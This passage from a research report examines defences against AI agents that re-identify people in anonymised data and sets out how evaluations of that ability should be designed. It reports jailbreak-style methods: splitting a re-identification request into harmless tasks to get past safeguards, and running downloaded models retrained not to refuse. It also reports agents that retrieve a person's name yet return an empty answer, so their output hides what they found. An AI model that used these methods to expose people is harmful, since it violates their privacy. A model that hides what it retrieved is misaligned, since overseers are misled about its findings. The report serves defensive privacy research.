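The researchers acknowledge that the low linkage rates for the letters are due more to the letters themselves than to the protection. More than half of the patients appear in only one letter, and discharge letters use much the same words about everyone. The letters had also already been de-identified, and the researchers had inserted new names, not the patients' own, to test the detectors, so a web search could not have confirmed a correct answer.

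The shortlist attack helps explain why this study and AgentDoxx disagree. When a neutral label such as "person" replaced the names, the model picked correctly for 12% of the letters, close to the 10% expected by chance, but for 34% of court judgments and 63% of a collection of news and other texts. Maier and colleagues think the model remembered the published texts. Realistic false names brought the rate for judgments down to 11%, but an attacker who knows the method can convert those names back into neutral labels.

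Maier and colleagues measured whether an attacker could recover names that the software had replaced, while Wen and Li measured whether the rest of the text could identify a person. Wen and Li's interviews describe careers that are documented on the web, but an ordinary discharge letter contains little that an agent could look up. Maier and colleagues are therefore probably right about an attacker who knows nothing else about the patient.

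Maier's conclusion does not extend to an attacker who already knows something about a patient. Maier and colleagues left dates unchanged, and Sweeney identified patients by comparing hospital records with local news stories. According to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a named clinic, a rare diagnosis and a date can together identify a child with cancer even after every listed identifier is removed. Maier's advice to "spend on recall, not on cleverer replacement" is sound for names, but a program that looks for names will not detect a rare combination of ordinary facts.

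### Controlling access

A secure research environment lets approved researchers analyse records on a system that the data holder controls and take away only their results, so an agent on the open web has no record to start from. A researcher could still remember one patient's details and look them up at home, but doing that for thousands of patients would take a lot of work.

The British health study UK Biobank, which has about half a million participants, shows how such an environment can fail. It withholds doctors' free-text notes and rare occupations, and since 2024 it has required nearly all researchers to work on its own platform. In April 2026, sellers offered its data in three listings on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) found that in two cases someone who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login. Researchers could download their results, and nobody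 checked whether those files contained participants' records. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

The repair has held up research because UK Biobank closed the platform until it could check every download, by hand at first and with software from early 2027. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) reported a phased reopening from September. But Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that in late October UK Biobank was still waiting for official approval, even though an outside security firm had cleared the platform. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) now refers to a staged reopening. UK Biobank is also trying to remove copies that researchers downloaded under its earlier rules.

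Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the case to argue that approving researchers in advance is not enough and that someone must remain accountable for what happens to the data afterwards. Checks on outputs are still worthwhile. They would have caught these exports even though the logins were valid, but they cannot undo an earlier download.

Limits on queries and page views make an attacker spend more time or use more accounts. The Decoder lists restricting access to user data and detecting automated scraping as possible responses to Lermen and colleagues' attack, but says that effective countermeasures are hard to find. If a forum let each visitor open 1,000 profiles a day, copying the 89,000 accounts in that attack would take one visitor 89 days, but 89 visitor accounts could do it in a day. The limit would hardly affect an attacker interested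 in one person, since the agents in AgentDoxx never ran more than ten searches per interview.

Not publishing a record, or not collecting it, is the most reliable defence, but researchers lose the most from it. Anthropic kept its interviews online after Li's report. Li had also asked the company to get new consent from the participants, but it only clarified in the data set's description what they had agreed to.

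Less drastic measures can also limit the data collected or shared. Li noticed that some interviewees could be identified only through their answers to the AI interviewer's follow-up questions, so an interviewer could ask fewer follow-ups. In AgentDoxx, the first of eight answers contained 47.7% of the personal details that came up, which suggests that a publisher could remove much of the risk by withholding the speaker's introduction. NIHR BioResource (2026), another British holder of volunteers' health data, gives researchers only the minimum data they need and considers the risk of re-identification before granting access.

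### What AI companies can stop

AI companies can also try to stop their models from identifying people. Wen and Li put an instruction not to re-identify anyone before the 143 unedited interviews. The mean identification rate fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a larger drop than any edit to the text produced.

The instruction's effect depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified nobody, while Gemini 3.7 Flash still identified 50.3%. Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more people with the instruction (47.6%) than without it (42.7%).

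A model that withholds a name may still have found it. In 37% of the answers that named nobody because of the instruction, the agent had retrieved the person's name. Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved the name in 62% of the interviews while scoring zero on identification. Anyone who can read such an agent's log can read the name there. In addition, 58% of the answers that named nobody because of the instruction still described the person, with details such as occupation, employer and field of research. One described a research fellow in biochemical engineering and gave two institutions, which is enough for a quick search.

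Instructions like this help most when nobody intends to identify anyone, as in the InferLink tests, where a similar instruction nearly ended accidental linking. Someone who wants a name will not add the instruction, so the company would have to build the restriction into its service. Krčo and colleagues found that GPT-5 often refused to guess people's attributes, so they used the older GPT-4.1 as their attacker. But Li and colleagues recorded no refusals from their three attackers. Li got past safeguards by splitting the work into harmless tasks. Looking for the paper that matches a description is ordinary library work, and the company cannot verify why the user wants the paper.

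These safeguards do not work on a model that an attacker has downloaded. A provider can add instructions, scan requests and close accounts only because the model runs on its own servers. An attacker who runs the model on their own computer has no account to close, and can leave out the instructions or retrain the model not to refuse. Legal bans are hard to enforce against private use for the same reason. Downloadable models were among the best attackers in AgentDoxx, and some could identify people even without a search service.

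### What individuals can do

Using separate accounts prevents someone who identifies one from immediately getting everything posted under the others. This works best if the accounts share no subjects. In Lermen and colleagues' film experiment, the attack did far better on users who had discussed many of the same films in both places. Keeping subjects separate may not be enough for people who write a great deal, since Iyyer's model recognized frequent Reddit users from their writing alone.

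Occasional false details give little protection. An agent weighs many clues together, so one invented birthday may lower its confidence only slightly. The Netflix attack similarly tolerated wrong ratings. In Paleka and colleagues' study, the volunteer who planted several falsehoods barely slowed the agent down. In AgentDoxx, a model tried to falsify every identifying detail in each interview, and the best attacker still identified more than half of the people. For better protection, a person would have to lie consistently from their first post, which defeats the purpose of an account for honest conversation.

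Rewriting posts before publishing them is more promising. At Staab and colleagues' prices, three rounds of rewriting on each of the vet's nine hundred forum posts would have cost less than $95. But checking posts one at a time would miss facts that identify her only in combination, such as the year she qualified and the cattle on the coast. The model would have to review the whole account with each new post, but Staab and colleagues tested only profiles of up to about 700 words. Old posts are harder to fix, because large public archives already hold copies of many Reddit comments.

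### What each defence relies on

| Defence | Why the facts stay apart | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names | Missing information | The remaining details identify the person |
| Targeted removal or attacker-guided rewriting | Missing information | The editing model overlooks a clue that a later attacker finds |
| False details | Missing information | The attacker trusts the remaining true details |
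| Not collecting or not publishing | Missing information | Another source holds the same facts |
| Secure research environment | Restricted access | Someone borrows a login or exports records |
| Limits on queries and scraping | Cost | The attacker uses many accounts or needs only one target |
| AI companies' instructions, refusals and bans | Cost | The attacker splits up the task or downloads a model |
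| Separate accounts | Missing information | Shared subjects or writing style link them |

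## What should evaluations of aggregation capability measure?

The reassuring results of the German hospital letters study and the alarming results of AgentDoxx differed largely because the two measured different things. Hospitals, regulators, AI companies and anyone else who wants to know how well agents combine scattered facts will have the same problem with most published tests.

### What existing tests cover

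Most privacy tests for agents look for careless disclosure during an ordinary task. *PrivacyLens* (2024) measures how often a model accidentally leaks private information while acting for a user. A GPT-4 agent did the preparatory steps and the models under test carried out only the last one, so the test did not measure their own choices about what to open. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) had agents complete whole tasks on simulated websites and counted a leak when an agent used a sensitive detail that the task did not need. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude all leaked information this way.

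Both tests start with a secret the agent already holds and check whether it leaks. In aggregation, no single source contains the secret. Ko and colleagues built InferLink because tests of access and disclosure do not show whether an agent can identify a person by combining anonymous traces. The tests that cover aggregation each measure one part of it.

| Test | What it scores | What it leaves out |
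|---|---|---|
| InferLink | Linking one person across two ten-row tables | Large files and the open web |
| AgentDoxx | Naming the speaker in an interview | People with few public traces |
| Lermen and colleagues | Naming an account's owner or matching two accounts | People who hide carefully |
| Patil and colleagues | Inferring a fact divided among several agents | Working out a plan, which the attacker receives ready-made |

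Lahjouji and Colaco compared 13 families of privacy benchmarks for agents and found none that follows an agent across databases, document collections, tools, memory and other agents under one stated policy. A system could pass separate tests of its database and its memory and still leak a salary that an agent reads from the database, saves in memory and later passes to another agent. The survey's checklist for a complete evaluation also includes the agent's intermediate steps, its usefulness and the burden on users, but few evaluations cover more than two or three of its items.

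According to the survey, such a benchmark is what the field most lacks. But none of the 13 families measures whether an agent can name the person behind an anonymous record, so a benchmark that filled the gap would still need tasks that test this.

### What AI companies report

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers tests in which someone pursues a harmful request over several turns of conversation. The model did worse than before in the conversations about tracking and surveillance. Anthropic had updated this set of conversations in June, for Claude Sonnet 5, to keep up with new threats.

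These tests measure whether a model goes along with a harmful request. A model can score well by refusing, even if it would be excellent at investigating, and a model with a high score may still help a user who splits the work into harmless-looking tasks.

For influence campaigns, Anthropic also measured ability by scoring how well a variant of the model with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert operation. The variant did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. The card's summary of its safeguards tests includes no such score for identifying anonymous writers or compiling dossiers, though the same method would suit both.

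Outside researchers are still asking for these tests, which suggests they are not yet routine. Wen and Li want safety evaluations to test explicitly for re-identification before a model's release. According to 爱范儿, Paleka and colleagues want companies to assess intrusive investigations of ordinary people as they already assess hacking.

### How many people can be found at all?

An attack's precision depends partly on the attacker's skill and partly on how many targets can be identified at all. Suppose an attacker investigates 1,000 forum accounts, and only 100 of the owners have a public trace that would identify them. The attack correctly names 55 of those 100 owners. It also gives names for 45 of the other 900, all of them wrong. So 55 of its 100 names are right, a precision of 55%.

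The same attack produces very different results when the number of findable owners changes:

| Findable owners out of 1,000 | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 550 | 0 | 100% |
| 500 | 275 | 25 | 92% |
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| 20 | 11 | 49 | 18% |

The table is slightly generous, because an attack can also give the wrong name for someone who is findable. Lermen and colleagues include both kinds of error in a general formula. Let π be the share of targets with a true match, R the recall, W the share of findable targets for whom the attack gives a wrong name, and F the share of the others for whom it gives any name at all. Then

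precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

If W is 6%, the 55 right answers stand beside 51 wrong ones, and precision falls to 52%.

A test cannot measure F if it includes only people who can be found. Every Hacker News user in the web-search experiment had a LinkedIn profile, every AgentDoxx interviewee has public pages, and every pair of InferLink tables has one person in common. In one of their experiments, Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 Reddit users who had no match, and other tests should do the same. InferLink could include pairs of tables with nobody in common, to see whether a model links records of two different people.

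The number of unfindable people in a test limits how low an F the test can establish. To reach 90% precision in the example, the attack could wrongly name only about six of the 900, so F would have to be 0.7% or less. Showing this with 95% confidence takes a test with about 450 unfindable people in which the attack wrongly names none of them.

### Recall at a fixed precision

The most useful headline figure is recall at a high precision fixed in advance, such as 90% or 99%, with the agent allowed to give no answer. An agent can score well on recall alone by always guessing, and can also score well on precision alone by naming only one obvious person. Recall at a fixed high precision shows how many people an attacker could expose with a list reliable enough to act on.

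This requires a confidence score for every answer. An agent that only returns a name or declines produces one pair of numbers, and researchers cannot tell how many more people it would have found with a looser standard. Lermen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their web-searching agent. The confidence threshold also has to be set separately for each model, since a "high" from Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less reliable than a "high" from most of the other strong models in AgentDoxx. The fair procedure is to choose the threshold on one group of people and report the results on another.

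Evaluations should report results at several candidate pool sizes, because success among 100 people is weak evidence of success among a million. In their Reddit experiment, Lermen and colleagues drew smaller pools from larger ones, kept the true match in each, and repeated the draws. Extending the trend to a million accounts, they projected about 35% recall at 90% precision. A similar projection for LinkedIn and Hacker News gave about 45%. A gap that large between two data sets is a good reason to label projections clearly and to trust them less the further they extend beyond the tested pool sizes.

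An agent on the open web has no fixed pool, so evaluators cannot deliberately make its task ten times larger. A complete evaluation therefore needs experiments on both a closed collection of known size and the real web.

### Better than whom, and at what price?

A success rate means little without a baseline. Evaluations of agents need three baselines, including a guessing baseline like the one critics applied to the Census Bureau's reconstruction.

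One baseline is a person with a search engine, working on the same targets for a fixed time. Paleka and colleagues hired professional investigators, which is the right comparison for a company or government that could have hired them anyway. A jealous former partner could not, so evaluations should also test people without training, both alone and with an agent. The difference between the two results shows how much the agent adds for the attackers it helps most.

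The other baseline is the same model without web search, since a model may remember famous people. This comparison should cover the model's confidence as well as its accuracy. AgentDoxx (Wen and Li) measured the share of interviews for which a model offered a name with high confidence. For Kimi K3, this share fell from 39.4% to 12.3% without web search, but more than 93% of those names were still right. DeepSeek-V4 Flash still labelled many names as certain without search, but the precision of its "very high" answers fell from 99% to 55%. An attacker could therefore rely on Kimi K3's confident answers from memory but not on DeepSeek's.

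Cost per correct result includes the money spent on failed searches. At $1 to $4 per profile, the agent that named 226 of 338 Hacker News users cost between $1.50 and $6 per correct name. In the invented example, investigating 1,000 accounts at $2 each would cost $2,000, or $36 for each of the 55 correct names. If someone also spent ten minutes checking each of the 100 names at an investigator's $72 an hour, the cost per correct name would rise to $58. If all 1,000 owners were findable, it would be less than $4 before checking. When few targets are findable, reports that give only the price of a search leave out most of an attacker's cost per correct name.

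### What the agent does along the way

Some agents link people although nobody asked them to. To measure this, an evaluation has to keep the data the same and change only the request, as Ko and colleagues did with their three versions of each task. A link should count wherever it occurs, since naming someone in the second reply does harm even if the final report leaves the name out. An evaluation also needs a score for usefulness, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would rank first. For usefulness, Ko and colleagues scored only whether the agent finished the task, so an agent that avoided a link by doing a cruder analysis would lose no points. A better score would also grade the quality of the analysis.

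An evaluation should record what the agent retrieved separately from what it answered, as AgentDoxx shows. Wen and Li's instruction not to re-identify anyone cut correct naming by 71%, but the share of runs in which the person's name appeared in the search results fell by only 43%, from 76.6% to 43.8%. One agent made eight searches, two of them using the person's real name, received eight pages that named the person, and then returned an empty list. A test that scored only answers would have counted this run as a success for the instruction.

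An agent's own search queries are better evidence that it has recognised the right person than a name in its search results, since a page may list dozens of people. In the ordinary AgentDoxx runs, once an agent had searched for the right person's name, it ended with the right answer more than 99% of the time. Evaluators can check the queries for that name automatically if they keep complete logs. These logs need the same protection as the answers because they contain the names.

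### People wrongly named

At 90% precision, an attacker who produces 10,000 names wrongly names 1,000 people. Evaluations should therefore report the number of real people wrongly named per 1,000 targets, alongside precision. In the invented example, this figure is 45. The count should include people who have no connection with the data, since they are the least likely to find out that they were named.

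The harm from a wrong name depends on what the record contains. Someone wrongly named as the subject of a psychiatric history may lose a job, while the same error in an interview about spreadsheets is a nuisance. Paleka and colleagues had false statements in their dossiers rated for possible harm, and re-identification tests could rate wrong names the same way.

Tests of defences also need this figure, because a defence such as replacing true details with false ones may lower the success rate partly by steering agents to an innocent person.

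### Can an agent infer an institution's secret?

All the tests so far concern people, and there is much less evidence on institutions. Tests on institutions can use secrets that have since become public, because grading answers about a current secret would confirm it.

To test whether an agent can infer that a hospital plans to close its maternity ward, evaluators could choose 50 hospitals that announced such a closure and 50 similar ones that did not, give the agent only material from before each announcement, and ask which wards will close. Without the second group, an agent that always predicted closure would get a perfect score. The announcements have to be more recent than the model's training data, which might otherwise include them. Evaluators would also need saved copies of web pages, because live pages change after the announcement.

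Patil and colleagues score separately whether the attacker reached the correct conclusion and whether it obtained every intermediate fact, and this test could use both scores. An attacker that lacked a fact may have met a real barrier. But if it had all the facts and drew the wrong conclusion, the defence should not count as having worked, because next year's model may reason better.

The same two scores would also work for the proposed test of mosaic claims, in which an agency runs an agent with and without the disputed document.

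### Agents as the intruder

Statistical offices already test data releases by recruiting people to try to identify individuals in them. Britain's Office for National Statistics has done this with census tables and survey data. In a typical test, the office gives volunteers the data in a secure setting, lets them search the internet, and asks them to name people and say how sure they are. Staff then compare the claims with the original records. The American health department tested Safe Harbor in a similar way, with the hospital system checking the matches.

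The UK's data protection regulator asks data holders to imagine a "motivated intruder" who starts with no inside knowledge but wants to identify someone. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know the target. Holders need not assume that the intruder has hacking skills or would commit burglary. The regulator introduced the test in 2012, and its wording hardly needs to change for agents. A reasonably competent person in 2026 can have an agent read every interview in a file and search for each speaker, so holders should assume that the intruder will do this.

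An agent can also stand in for the intruder. Suppose the hospital with 200 transplant interviews ran four different models on each one before publication. At $1 to $4 per attempt, the runs would cost between $800 and $3,200, while a human intruder who spent an hour on each interview would cost $14,400. The hospital knows who the patients are, so it can count right names, wrong names and abstentions. It could then edit or withhold the interviews whose patients were correctly named and run the test again.

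The second run must start without access to anything the editing system found. When Li and colleagues tested rewritten interviews, each attack was a new request containing only the instructions and the rewritten text. They also had a model from a different family judge how much useful information had survived, so that the judge would not favour the rewriting model's style.

Agents can leak parts of a record through their search queries, a risk that human intruders in a secure room mostly avoid. Running a downloadable model on the hospital's own computers keeps the interviews in the building, but the model's queries still go to a search company. A query that combines a transplant with sea snails and drones reveals part of the record the hospital is trying to protect. The hospital would need a contract with a search provider that keeps no record of queries, or its own copy of the relevant pages.

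Human intruders are still useful because they can telephone a colleague, recognise a neighbour or notice that a model has overlooked something obvious. Regulators who want data holders to test should also remove disincentives like the one in Safe Harbor, so that holders who test and fix the problems they find are better off than those who never test.

### Where the right answers come from

Evaluators need to know who the targets are, and each way of finding out distorts the results.

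| Source of answers | What it does well | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Real lives, and a judge who knows the truth | People with dangerous secrets stay away |
| Cleaned public profiles | Real writing and a known name | The owners never hid, so they are easier to find |
| Split accounts | Thousands of exact matches without naming anyone | Two halves of one account resemble each other |
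| Synthetic people | Nobody to expose, and full control of the clues | No traces on the web, and clues as neat as the author made them |
| The holder's own records | Real data and exact answers | Only the holder can check, and results cover one group |

Testing on volunteers raises the hardest ethical question, because a dossier on one person also covers relatives who never agreed to it. In the dossier study, 42% of volunteers thought that AI assistants should normally refuse to profile people and 14% thought they should normally help, according to 爱范儿. Evaluators could reduce the harm by having the agent leave out relatives' health and relationships, but the test would then miss some of the most damaging findings.

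When an evaluation uses cleaned public profiles, the score depends on which details were removed. Recall would probably have been lower if Lermen and colleagues had also removed universities and coworkers' names, and it isn't obvious whether they should have. Splitting accounts avoids that choice, but it only tests whether an agent can match two accounts, and linking two pseudonyms doesn't by itself reveal the person's name.

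AgentDoxx attributes generated replies to real people. Wen and Li warn that nobody should treat these replies as evidence of what those people think. The risk of someone doing so would become serious if the collection leaked.

Where no set of correct answers exists, an evaluation can honestly report only a count of confirmed cases, without a percentage, as Ko and colleagues did for the AOL histories. No single source of answers is good enough, so the strongest evidence is a result that holds across several sources with different biases.

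### Should researchers publish these tests?

A benchmark about real people also contains a list of their identities, and working attack code saves the next attacker some effort. Most researchers in this field have therefore published their results but withheld the tools or data behind them. Lermen and colleagues released neither their code nor their processed data, and Paleka and colleagues withheld the details of their agent. Ko and colleagues put the InferLink code online, and Patil and colleagues published both code and data, which is much safer when the tables are invented.

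Withholding prevents outsiders from checking the scores. Lermen and colleagues justify publishing their findings on the grounds that the capability already exists in models anyone can use, and that users and platforms cannot respond to it if they don't know about it. A list of which models identify people best might guide attackers, but they can compare models themselves for a few dollars, so a hospital deciding whether to release interviews has more to gain from the list.

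To settle this, Wen and Li are designing a hosted service that would let approved researchers test models without receiving the interviews or the answers. The service would have to prevent a model from revealing the identities in its output. Keeping the questions private also keeps them out of the training data of later models, which could otherwise score well from memory. An independent body would be a better host than an AI company ranking its own models.

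### Why one test is not enough

Evaluation results go out of date quickly. On the same 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, named 42.0% of the speakers with web search, and GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, named 95.1% at its highest reasoning setting. The comparison exaggerates the progress, because the first is a small model and Wen and Li had chosen interviews that at least one attacker could solve. Even so, a publisher who accepted the remaining risk after testing with the older model would have been badly wrong about it fifteen months later.

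Scores can also change because the web does, as people publish papers, change jobs and appear in newly digitised archives. To separate this effect from improvements in the models, evaluators can rerun an old model alongside each new one. If the old model's score has risen, there is probably more to find online. Downloadable models are best for this, because companies withdraw their older hosted models.

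AI companies should run these tests before each major release, on both the model they intend to sell and a version that does not refuse. Data holders should repeat their own tests when a clearly stronger model appears, including on files they have already published, so that they can stop distributing risky files and warn the people an agent can now identify.
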